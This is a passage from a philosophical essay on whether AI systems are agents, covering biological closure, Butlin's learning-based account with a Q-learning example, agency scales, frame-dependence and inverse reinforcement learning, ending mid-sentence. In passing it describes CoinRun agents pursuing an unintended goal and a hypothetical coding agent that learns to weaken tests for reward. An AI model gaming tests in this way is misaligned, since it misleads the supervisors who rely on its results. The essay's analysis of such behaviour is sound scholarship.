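Jaeger reaches a similar conclusion by asking whom an algorithm serves. He quotes the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s definition of a software agent as a program that acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization". He accepts that programs can have purposes and can select tasks without direct human intervention, but argues that a programmer, designer or data scientist has always supplied the objectives, the data and the computing environment. In machine learning this happens so indirectly that people overlook it, yet even a language model has the set task of continuing text by finding patterns in enormous amounts of data. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm acts on behalf of a real agent "or it does not act at all".

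Something can act on another's behalf without being a mere tool. An estate agent sells a house for its owner and is an agent in every sense. Unlike a mere tool, she also has a life of her own to maintain, so the argument depends on closure after all. Jaeger's alternative, that an algorithm "does not act at all", also makes his claim very hard to test. When the CoinRun agents ran past the coin, they did something nobody wanted. Jaeger could say that they were not really acting, but then no behaviour, however unwelcome to the system's builders, could count against his claim.

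He paired this argument with predictions about what algorithms would be able to do, which have held up less well. In 2023 he divided general intelligence into seven abilities and held that algorithms could manage only three: reasoning, problem solving and learning. He said they could not use common sense, cope with ambiguity, form new representations of what they knew or set their own goals. Computer programs, he wrote, had no room for double meanings. AI progress has contradicted much of this. Barandiaran and Almendros report that language models can explain jokes and have passed tests of common-sense reasoning designed to be hard for them. AI agents also routinely turn vague requests into workable plans.

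Jaeger also expected algorithms to need people to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future. That is also out of date, because agents now use tools directly and can work for long stretches unaided. However, success at mathematical proof does not count against him, because he listed long proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms already outperformed people.

He also predicts that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory. This is harder to assess because his definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals. A computer that outperformed people at everything else would still not qualify, so no benchmark can refute or support that part of the prediction. The argument from closure doesn't need any of these predictions, since an algorithm might surpass every human scientist and still have nothing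 at stake.

### Could a program maintain itself?

If agency depends on organisation rather than size, as Jaeger insists, a program might have the right organisation. He grants that *abstract rewriting systems* already come close. In these systems, a program consists of expressions that transform other expressions, and the operations can change the program's own rules. Researchers have used them to model closure, with sets of expressions that keep producing one another. Jaeger therefore concedes that, at first sight, nothing prevents an algorithm from capturing the dynamics of living things.

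The first of his three replies is that present AI systems do not work like this, because their instructions and computing environment are set from outside and stay fixed, however many parameters they have. This is true of the systems he discusses, but it does not rule out future systems that do work like this. He also cites mathematical arguments, going back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. But an incomplete model might still include whatever matters for having a purpose, so this reply needs a further argument about what is left out.

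The reply he relies on most concerns hardware. In a cell, the machinery that reads the genes consists partly of proteins that the cell made by reading its genes, so the "software" builds the "hardware" that runs it. Computer engineers deliberately keep the two separate so that any program can run on any suitable machine. A simulated cell may therefore produce simulated membranes, but it does nothing to produce the chips it runs on, and it does no work to stay in existence. People can store it, erase it and load it again with no loss.

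This is a real difference, though not quite the one Jaeger describes. Laboratories can also freeze a human embryo and thaw it years later, and while frozen the embryo does no work to stay in existence either. Unlike the program, though, the thawed embryo has to rebuild itself continually or die. Jaeger accepts that a machine might one day do the same if an algorithm could generate its own hardware to suit its own goals, but he thinks this would need new materials and a new kind of computing. His argument therefore applies to programs on conventional computers and doesn't rule out artificial agents in general.

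Some AI researchers treat the difference as a problem to work on. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) want machine learning to draw on *enactivism*, which understands perception and thought as the activity of an organism in its surroundings. They separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its standards come from the system itself. In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples labelled with correct answers, the answer to both is no. A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards and can evaluate over time whether its behaviour led to good results, but it does so using a reward function that somebody else wrote.

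Rafiee and Sutton classify language models under supervised learning. Since developers now also train these models with rewards, they arguably belong under reinforcement learning. Either way, the standards come from outside the model. Researchers have tried to reduce this dependence with internal rewards for curiosity or learning progress, but Rafiee and Sutton say that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". They also leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as candidates. The choice matters because a robot vacuum cleaner would already count as self-maintaining if keeping a battery charged were enough.

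### An agent that has to pay to keep running

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, August 2026) proposes a more demanding test. It describes a small software agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. The agent is a neural network with 416 weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a secret cryptographic key fixes all of them. At each step, the agent must prove that its weights still match its key, and the blockchain rejects the step if they don't. The proof reveals nothing about the key.

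In one version, the agent also has running costs. Each step deducts 10,000 lamports, the smallest unit of the blockchain's currency, from an account tied to the agent's key. The account held 12,000,000 lamports at the start of a 168-step run and 10,320,000 at the end. The blockchain stops accepting steps when the balance reaches 10,000,000, so the agent had enough left for another 32. Suzuki confirmed the rule by draining a disposable agent's account, after which the blockchain rejected that agent's next step. The operator supplied the money, the agent earns nothing, and the currency on this test network has no value.

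Suzuki compares the design with the three conditions himself and claims less than one might expect.

The agent meets the individuality condition only in a much weaker sense than a cell does. Its key gives it an identity that doesn't depend on how an observer describes it, and the ledger gives it a history that nobody can forge. But Suzuki says these make the agent identifiable and persistent, not self-producing. In Jonas's terms, its identity is still on loan, because the agent did not make its key, and its operator, who keeps the key on a single computer, could seize the agent.

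Another version of the agent partly meets the condition of *interactional asymmetry*, because it influences what it will encounter. It sends out a request that depends on its last output, and a designated partner returns a signed answer that becomes its next input. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly judge that language models with tools partly meet the condition. Suzuki notes that a partner who always cooperates is a poor substitute for an indifferent world.

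*Normativity.* Suzuki's agent fails this condition. It stops if the money in its account runs out, which resembles precariousness, but Suzuki rightly calls this an externally wired condition for halting. A hungry bacterium changes how it swims, whereas the agent can run out of money without the shortage affecting what it does beforehand. Some versions of the agent have simulated drives, including one called "energy", but these do not track the account balance, and Suzuki leaves connecting the two to later work.

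If the agent earned its own fees, say by selling weather forecasts, its survival would depend on its activity, which is closer to the circle that Gambarotto and Mossio describe. But that circle would still depend on customers who wanted its forecasts, as the kettle's depends on people who want hot water. A human forecaster depends on customers too, but her body turns the food she buys into more of herself, while the agent's fees would pay other people to keep computers running.

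The design also shows that freedom from control is different from self-maintenance. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki's project irrevocably gave up the authority to change the programs that govern the agent's steps on the blockchain. The operator can still stop the agent by switching off the computer that produces its proofs. Even if nobody could stop the agent, it would have no more at stake.

### Ends beyond survival

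Closure may explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, but most of the ends that people care about have little to do with staying alive. Tomczyk points out that bodily survival does not explain why anyone writes a book, watches a film or votes. She attributes these activities to the person, a higher-level system of mental processes with goals of its own. This weakens the case against machines, because philosophers who ask whether a being is autonomous usually have in mind ends such as a career or a cause, and metabolism gives no basis for choosing among these.

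Barandiaran and Almendros answer that self-maintenance also occurs at a second level, in a person's habits, which support one another and persist because she keeps acting on them. A philosopher struggles to write a paper correctly because she thinks of herself as a philosopher, and the struggle helps to keep her one. On their view, her norms come from preserving that identity rather than her body. This accounts for far more of human life than metabolism does. It is less convincing when self-determination is most visible, as when the philosopher decides that philosophy was a mistake and retrains as a nurse, because she is then giving up the identity that was supposed to supply her norms.

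If habits can supply norms, a being might have purposes of its own without a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues said in 2009 that their definition of agency was not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk agrees, and expects that an artificial system meeting the conditions would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Language models don't qualify on this account because conversation leaves their networks unchanged, so they cannot form habits by acting. It would be harder to exclude an agent whose activity continually reshaped it and whose abilities decayed when it stopped acting. Such an agent might have a norm of its own, but it would not have chosen that norm, just as the bacterium did not choose to live.

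## The case that agency does not need self-determination

Animals choose very little of what they pursue. A dog that works out how to open a fridge never decided to like cheese, but it would be strange to deny that the dog is acting to get the cheese. Some philosophers conclude that agency does not require self-determination. They look for *minimal agency*, the least a system needs to count as acting towards a goal, and some of them think machines already have it. They don't require the machine to maintain itself, as theorists of biological autonomy do, or to reflect on its ends.

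Theories of minimal agency have to distinguish agents from other things that move. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from standards of success. A glacier carves a valley, but it cannot do this well or badly, because no standard applies to it. A heart can do badly, because its biological function is to pump blood, but it is not an agent either. These theories therefore have to explain what a dog has that a heart lacks.

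### Learning to respond

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the answer was learning. In Butlin's summary of his theory, something that a system does is an action if:

1. the system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its surroundings;
2. it learns to produce a certain output when it is in those states; and
3. it learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

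Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation, the state now becomes connected to pecking. On Dretske's view, the state thereby comes to represent red pellets, so a kind of thought governs the pecking.

Without the learning requirement, a thermostat would count as an agent. It has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but its designer made that connection. Evolution made a similar connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske had not shown why the connection must come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement but admits that it needs more defence. It implies that a bacterium whose swimming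 is entirely inborn is not an agent, while a machine that learns might be one. Those who tie agency to self-maintenance believe the opposite.

Dretske himself wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because a thing cannot be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this odd, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

### Learning what an output leads to

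Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels pictures. In training, it assigned each picture a probability for each of 1,000 categories, and an algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely. Eventually certain patterns of activity in the network occurred in response to pictures of pandas and produced the output "panda", and they came to produce it because of that link to pandas. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it performs a function, like the heart, and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

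AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, and its outputs had no effect on which picture it received next. In *reinforcement learning*, the feedback is a number, the reward, which doesn't indicate what the best output would have been, and each output helps determine the next input. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do, received only the pixels on the screen and the score. Some moves earn no points but are necessary to reach a position where points are available, so DQN had to learn to use the effects of its own moves.

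On Butlin's *instrumental view*, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as the result of a process that includes learning and is *sensitive to instrumental value*. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

A program might have two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the episode. Option B gives no immediate reward but leads to a second position, where the move "collect" gives a reward of 3. The program discounts later rewards, so a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size. This makes B worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while A is worth 1.

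The program has to discover this. DQN's method, *Q-learning*, keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the *temporal difference error*:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor (here 0.9). Q(s′, a′) is the program's current estimate of the reward that will follow from its best move in the new position. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the program makes each correction in full.

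1. The program tries A. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate for A rises to 1.
2. It tries B. There is no reward, and the estimate for "collect" is still 0, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. B still looks worthless.
3. From the second position it tries "collect". The error is 3 + 0 − 0 = 3, and the estimate for "collect" rises to 3.
4. In a later episode it tries B again, because such programs occasionally test options that look worse. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and the estimate for B rises to 2.7.

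From then on the program prefers B. Credit for the 3 has passed back to the move that made it possible, and in a longer game it would keep passing back one step at a time.

A learner sensitive only to immediate reward has a discount factor of 0. Its error at step 4 is 0 + 0 × 3 − 0 = 0, so it assigns B a value of 0 and always takes the reward of 1. It may have learned that collecting is worth 3, but that doesn't affect the value it assigns to B.

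### Two programs that behave alike

A program can also learn to choose B through supervised learning, from examples in which B is marked as the right answer. Butlin denies that this program is an agent. The trainer marked B as correct because of the 3 that follows it, but the program learned without taking the 3 into account. Two programs could therefore make the same choice in every situation even though only one is an agent.

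This makes agency depend on a system's history, and Butlin accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. That is hard to believe, since the replica could make a plan and carry it out right away. Butlin answers that it is hard to distinguish AlexNet from DQN with a theory based only on what happens just before an output, because neither network does much reasoning then. This is a fair point about those two networks, but the replica does reason before it acts, so a history of learning may be only one way to become an agent.

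The emphasis on history is useful for thinking about real software, since engineers often stop a system's learning before they release it. On Butlin's view the system remains an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. So it doesn't matter that a conversation leaves a language model's network unchanged, which counted against the model for those who look for self-maintaining habits.

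### A goal that someone else supplied

An engineer chose both the rewards and the discount factor in the two-option example. With a discount factor of 0.3, B would be worth only 0.9 and the program would learn to take A. At a symposium on agency in May 2026, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that an agent pursues its own ends, whereas AI systems have goals that people assign to them. Facal (2026) reports his talk in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, along with one by Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning. She found that reinforcement learners have rudimentary forms of agency, which are limited because designers specify the goals.

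Butlin can accept all of this. He distinguishes having a function from having a goal, and neither requires a choice. Part of a system has a function if selection or learning preserved it because of its effects. A whole system has a goal if its learning favoured outputs for what they contributed to reward over an episode, because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment from one step to the next. He adds that he is not describing what having a goal in mind is for a person. His program has a goal in the sense that B is a better move for it than A, by a standard it acquired through its own learning.

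Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at the same symposium, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. This seems right about agency, since nobody thinks a child stops being an agent because her parents taught her what to want. It is weaker as an argument about self-determination. Facal reports that Sebo distinguishes *minimal agency* from *intentional agency*, which adds beliefs and desires, and from *rational agency*, which adds the ability to revise them in light of reasons. A two-option learner has no rational agency.

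### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a reinforcement learner has a form of agency that "may reasonably be called action for reasons" if it searches ahead with a model of its environment.

The Q-learning program above stores 2.7 for B but keeps no record of why. A program with a model instead stores two facts, that B leads to the second position and that collecting there gives a reward of 3, and uses them to choose an action. Suppose that collecting stops being rewarded, and that each program learns this by starting an episode in the second position. The Q-learning program cuts its estimate for "collect" to 0, but its estimate for B is still 2.7, so it will still rank B above A until it has tried B again. The program with a model recalculates and switches to A immediately. Butlin argues that such a program acts for reasons because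 it represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that this shows only *goal-directed control*, in which a system calculates the value of actions from their expected outcomes. Parts of the human brain may make similar calculations about how to move an arm, which the person can't reflect on or experience. Dung argues that if calculating were enough, such movements might count as intentional actions. He suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether a less demanding condition would also be enough.

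The two philosophers disagree about how much "reason" implies, not about what the program does, and Dung counts goal-directed control as a high level of goal-directedness. Dung's standard would exclude most animals if it were the only way to act for reasons, so it is a poor test of agency in general. But a being that meets it can ask whether its grounds for acting are good, and self-determination requires at least that. The program with a model can discover that B no longer yields a reward, but it cannot ask whether the reward is worth having.

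### Where language models fall

Developers train language models by both methods. A model first learns to predict the next word of existing text. Butlin classes this with supervised learning, because the feedback is the correct word and the model's guesses don't affect what it reads next. A model with only this training is not an agent in his sense. When it writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it never learned to choose a word for the sake of what would follow. Butlin's ranking depends on how systems learned to do what they do, while *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) ranks them by what they can do. It places systems built on large models above other reinforcement learners because they meet its conditions for agency more fully.

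Few people now use a model that has had only the initial training. Developers also adjust chatbots with rewards based on human preferences. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that the adjusted models were consistently worse at predicting text than the models they came from, even when the text was the kind of conversation they had been adjusted to produce. The adjusted models were evidently doing something other than predicting. Whether they were pursuing goals in Butlin's sense depends on what the second stage of training rewards.

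*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes training on preferences as a single-step decision problem: the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score. That resembles a *bandit problem*, in which a system learns which of several options scores highest but its choices never change the situation. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, which would exclude chatbots. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that one can also treat each word, or piece of a word, as a separate action, and the text so far as the situation. The start of a response then changes the situation in which the model produces the rest.

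Butlin's discussion of another method supports the word-by-word description. In *Monte Carlo control*, a program waits until an episode ends and then credits each action with all the reward that followed it. The program never represents which situation an action led to, but Butlin considers the method sufficient for agency because where the actions led still affects what the program learns. Training a chatbot with a single score for each whole response works similarly. Such a chatbot is arguably an agent, but only over very short episodes. It has learned to begin an answer in ways that lead to a good answer, which is different from learning to steer a conversation.

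Coding agents are a clearer case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's single response with a run of, say, 50 steps, in which each tool call changes what the model faces next and success or failure may be clear only at the end. Developers then have to work out which step to credit or blame. This is the same problem as with the 3 and option B, but with many more steps in between. If an agent learns in this way to reproduce a fault before changing the code, it has learned to take a step that earns no immediate reward.

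One remedy in the guide is to keep only the successful runs and train the model to imitate them. Engineers call this supervised learning, but the model's actions affected what it encountered during those runs, and the selection favoured actions that led to success. The process as a whole should therefore meet Butlin's criterion. If it does, many of today's AI agents are agents in his sense, whether or not they chose their goals.

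### Agency without intelligence

Floridi and Sanders's 2004 test is even more permissive. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) lists the test's three criteria as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Autonomy here means only that the system acts without constant direction from outside, and adaptability means that experience changes what it does. The criteria don't include having goals, let alone choosing them. A program that solves bandit problems seems to meet all three, although Butlin would exclude it.

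Floridi later described language models as having "agency without intelligence", meaning that they get things done but understand nothing. The phrase is attractive because it lets people take the models' effects seriously without crediting them with minds. However, it fits the 2004 criteria less well than one might expect. Formosa and colleagues, who cite Floridi with approval, say that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens. If that were true, the models would fail the test of adaptability.

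Barandiaran and Almendros consider the phrase dangerous. They name Floridi among those who assume without argument that language models are agents, and they give two reasons to be more careful. In nature, mental capacities grew out of the evolution of agency, not out of playing chess, so calling a language model an agent implies that it is already on the way to having a mind. Technology companies also sell their products as "agents", so they have an interest in the looser use of the word. Barandiaran and Almendros also worry about the words "without intelligence", because people who regard these systems as stupid machines tend to overlook what they can do, including the harm they can cause. They describe the systems in almost the opposite way to Floridi, as producing results that would take a person great intelligence but not being autonomous agents.

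The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks. Animals that acted may have been the ancestors of animals that thought, but it doesn't follow that everything that acts is developing towards thought. DQN, for example, learned to play Atari games without getting any closer to having a mind. The warning about underestimating language models is better founded, and AI progress since Floridi coined the phrase "without intelligence" has made that description much harder to defend.

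### Scales and thresholds

If a game-playing program and a human being are both agents, it would help to say how they differ. Boden made an early attempt in *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), which described three dimensions of autonomy. She wanted to reconcile two intuitions. The first is that a creature has less autonomy the more its surroundings control it, like the ant whose winding path the AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained as a series of reactions to bumps in the ground. The second, common among robot builders at the time, is that a machine that follows a plan somebody put inside it is only a puppet. Boden thought both were right, so she considered both a creature's own past and the origin of its controlling mechanisms.

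Boden's examples include simulated robots whose control networks researchers evolved artificially. If a task didn't require whiskers, the network sometimes lost its connections to them and used the spare units for the eyes. The robot has some autonomy on Boden's second dimension because nobody designed this arrangement, but none on her third because it can't reflect on it. People's autonomy also varies. Boden quotes workers the writer Studs Terkel interviewed about their jobs, including a bank teller who felt "caged", and concludes that inhuman working conditions had reduced their autonomy.

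Dung separates five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He doesn't combine them into a single score because a system can be high on one and low on another. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome who can move only her eyes can reflect and plan as well as anyone, but she has little efficacy, which is the power to affect the world without help. Dung says that language models without tools have no efficacy because they only produce text for people to act on, and that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt. An agent with tools can have efficacy even if it does nothing until somebody asks. If it edits the code a company uses to calculate tax, it changes what customers pay.

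Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, assess agency by seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of these more or less independently. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a low "agential profile", as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. They note that people still specify most of the end goals of AI agents, but treat this as a fact about present systems. The independence in their seventh capacity is operational, and none of the seven requires a system to have chosen its ends.

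van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that such scales leave out something important. They want a threshold, because people treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. We rely on machines, they say, but we do not trust them. Their threshold is a kind of autonomy they call "authentic". Every autonomous system starts with goals that a programmer or nature gave it, but an agent also forms new ones as a result of what it, as an individual, has experienced. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then starts trying to crack open whatever it finds. Single-celled organisms don't qualify, since their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are.

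In 2024 van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models were not yet agents, because people prescribed what the models should learn and how. They made a partial exception for the characters in Smallville, a simulated town. A language model controlled each character and made plans using a growing record of that character's experiences, so they thought the characters could be called genuine agents inside the simulation. They doubted that the design would work in the open world. In July 2026 Chai and Railton wrote that most modern AI agents had components for memory and continual adaptation. An assistant that keeps a record of its past work, and sets itself new tasks based on what it finds there, may well count as an agent.

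Formosa and colleagues are much stricter. They distinguish *basic agency*, which a bacterium has, from *full autonomy*, which requires that an agent's values are authentically its own and that it can examine and revise them. They deny that current AI has either. Their argument that AI lacks full autonomy is persuasive. They compare AI systems to people whose upbringing under oppression gave them values they never had a chance to question, and add that the systems cannot criticise their values at all. But people who grow up under oppression are still agents, so the comparison supports distinguishing agency from autonomy.

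Their case against basic agency in AI is weaker. Formosa and colleagues define basic agency as the capacity to act towards goals in a way that responds to the environment, and exclude AI because designers specified its objectives in advance. But the definition does not depend on who specified the goals. If basic agents had to define their own objectives, the bacterium would not qualify either. They could reply that the bacterium's goal is its own survival, but that is the argument from self-maintenance, which has to succeed on its own.

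| Account | What it measures | A simple case that qualifies | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boden | Three dimensions of control over behaviour | None, since autonomy has no threshold | None given in 1993 |
| Dung | Five dimensions of agency | A bacterium, on some dimensions | Some goal-directedness, but little autonomy or efficacy without tools |
| Chai and Railton | Seven capacities | A sponge larva or robot vacuum cleaner | Agents built on them have higher profiles, with end goals mostly from people |
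| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Whether individual experience shapes actions and goals | A cat or a capuchin monkey | Not yet agents in 2024, except perhaps in a simulation |
| Formosa and colleagues | Basic agency, then full autonomy | A bacterium, for basic agency | Neither |

### Does "agent" still mark a difference?

By Butlin's definition, the program that learned to prefer B is an agent, although everything it has learned fits into three numbers. The definition might therefore seem too broad, because a word that covers both this program and a person may not be very useful. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) notes that in the most basic sense anything that does anything is an agent, and *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects to how broadly the word is used.

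The three-number program nevertheless differs observably from an image classifier, because it responds to the results of its actions. If "collect" stops producing reward, the program will try B a couple more times and then go back to A. Suppose a zoo uses AlexNet's labels to decide which animals to feed, and the pandas are getting fat. AlexNet will go on labelling pandas correctly, because the consequences of its labels never influenced it. The difference matters in practice for larger systems. If a coding agent has learned to weaken tests because weak tests lead to reward, forbidding one way of weakening them may only lead it to another, so its supervisors need to know what it has learned to aim at.

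Butlin also excludes programs that plan with a model their programmers supplied, because planning by itself involves no learning. This part of the line is less convincing. It would exclude a traditional chess program that searches ahead using the rules of the game, even though the program responds to every change on the board. Dung counts chess engines as goal-directed because one can predict their moves better by assuming that they want to capture the queen. It seems perverse to call the three-number program an agent but not the chess program. Whether a system is sensitive to what its actions lead to may matter more than whether it learned that sensitivity.

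Calling something a minimal agent does not settle how far to trust it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a cat that likes to push things off tables. Its owners can't predict exactly what it will do, but they know what to expect, so they stop leaving mugs out unattended. They don't trust the cat with the mugs precisely because they regard it as an agent.

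## The case that agency depends on how an observer describes a system

A traditional chess program is goal-directed by Dung's standard but not an agent by Butlin's. Some philosophers and computer scientists think both could be right, because whether a system is an agent depends partly on choices an observer makes before looking at it, such as where the system ends and what counts as pursuing a goal.

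### The intentional stance

Much of this thinking goes back to Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, she assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. People who play against a chess program usually take the intentional stance. They can't trace its millions of instructions, but they expect it to take an undefended queen.

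For Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behavior well. *True Believers* (1981) places this view between two others. Realists think that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter that observers can only guess at. Interpretationists think that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett held that beliefs are objective, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can detect them.

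Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, saying that it closes a switch because it "wants" the room to be warmer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unifies behaviours that physiology would explain separately. A thermostat does poorly on this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

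### Where the system ends and what it causes

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the general claim that agency depends on the observer. They rearrange the 2009 conditions for agency into four: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice. Together these choices form a *reference frame*, and any measurement of agency is relative to one.

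An observer first has to decide where the system ends. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) described the same choice in software. Programs that learn Atari games commonly shrink the screen image before processing it, and engineers can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. The program behaves identically either way, but the mathematical analysis changes. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations occur equally often, and the only action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. A learner that can't tell them apart estimates that the action is worth 0.5. If an observer counts this limitation as part of the learner, the estimate is wrong in both situations, but if it counts as part of the environment, there is only one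 situation, with a random reward, and the estimate is right.

So the true value of an action can depend on where the boundary is drawn. This doesn't show that the learner's existence depends on the boundary, since both descriptions include a learner. Barandiaran and colleagues could also object that their condition has been changed. They required a system to distinguish *itself* from its surroundings, without relying on an observer, and the position of a cell's membrane doesn't depend on how a biologist describes the cell. Abel and colleagues accept that the choice of boundary may seem different in kind from the other choices, because it determines which system is under discussion, but they say their argument does not depend on it alone.

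The second condition concerns the source of action. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test to separate such cases, in which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

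Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If experimenters now put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice starts to reverse most of its moves. But if getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, it will stop adjusting to the ice. This shows that it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese, so the experiments can separate final goals from instrumental ones.

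Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the system is taken to include the process that created it. The thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would keep switching on the device in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. With that process included, the system is an agent, because the designers would have wired the thermostat the other way had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that the process of training a program by reinforcement learning is an agent, but that the finished program, which no longer learns, generally is not. This generalisation does not fit today's AI agents well. A coding agent's network is also fixed, but if a user tells it that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it will normally stop using the command.

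Abel and colleagues also rely on the point in *Discovering Agents* that the result depends on which variables the observer includes. If a modeller includes a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the method identifies the blueprint as a decision and accuracy as its goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if she leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if she leaves out accuracy instead. This relativity is mild, because all three models are compatible with one story about a designer who wanted accurate readings. The thermostat is better evidence for Abel and colleagues, since including its designers changes whether there is an agent at all.

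### Which goal does a thermostat have?

Goals are a harder criterion to apply, because an observer can describe anything as having one. Abel and colleagues give the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the rewards that an observed behaviour would maximise, makes this difficulty precise.

Suppose that turning the heating on raises a room's temperature by 1°C before the next reading, and leaving it off lowers the temperature by 1°C. An observer records what a thermostat does at four readings and considers three reward functions, counting only the reward for the next step:

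- *Comfort* subtracts a point for every degree between the next temperature and 20°C.
- *Landlord* subtracts 1 for fuel whenever the heating is on, and 5 for damp whenever it is off below 20°C.
- *Zero* gives 0 whatever happens.

| Reading | What the thermostat does | Comfort (on / off) | Landlord (on / off) | Zero (on / off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17°C | On | −2 / −4 | −1 / −5 | 0 / 0 |
| 19°C | On | 0 / −2 | −1 / −5 | 0 / 0 |
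| 21°C | Off | −2 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 23°C | Off | −4 / −2 | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

In every row, the thermostat's response scores at least as high as the alternative under all three functions. The record therefore fits a thermostat that wants comfort, one that wants to save a landlord money, and one that wants nothing. No further readings would refute *Zero*, which would fit even a thermostat wired backwards.

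The observer needs a further assumption to pick out one function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. This rules out *Zero*. A simple version of the rule adds up the gaps between the two responses, which come to 8 for *Comfort* and 10 for *Landlord*, so it selects *Landlord*. But doubling all the *Comfort* rewards would fit the record just as well and raise its total to 16. The observer therefore also has to choose a limit on the size of the rewards.

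The now standard assumption, *maximum entropy*, is that a system chooses better options more often but is otherwise as random as possible. This also excludes *Zero*, under which the thermostat would turn the heating on half the time at every temperature. It still leaves many candidates. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the rewards compatible with a given pattern of behaviour are exactly those of the form

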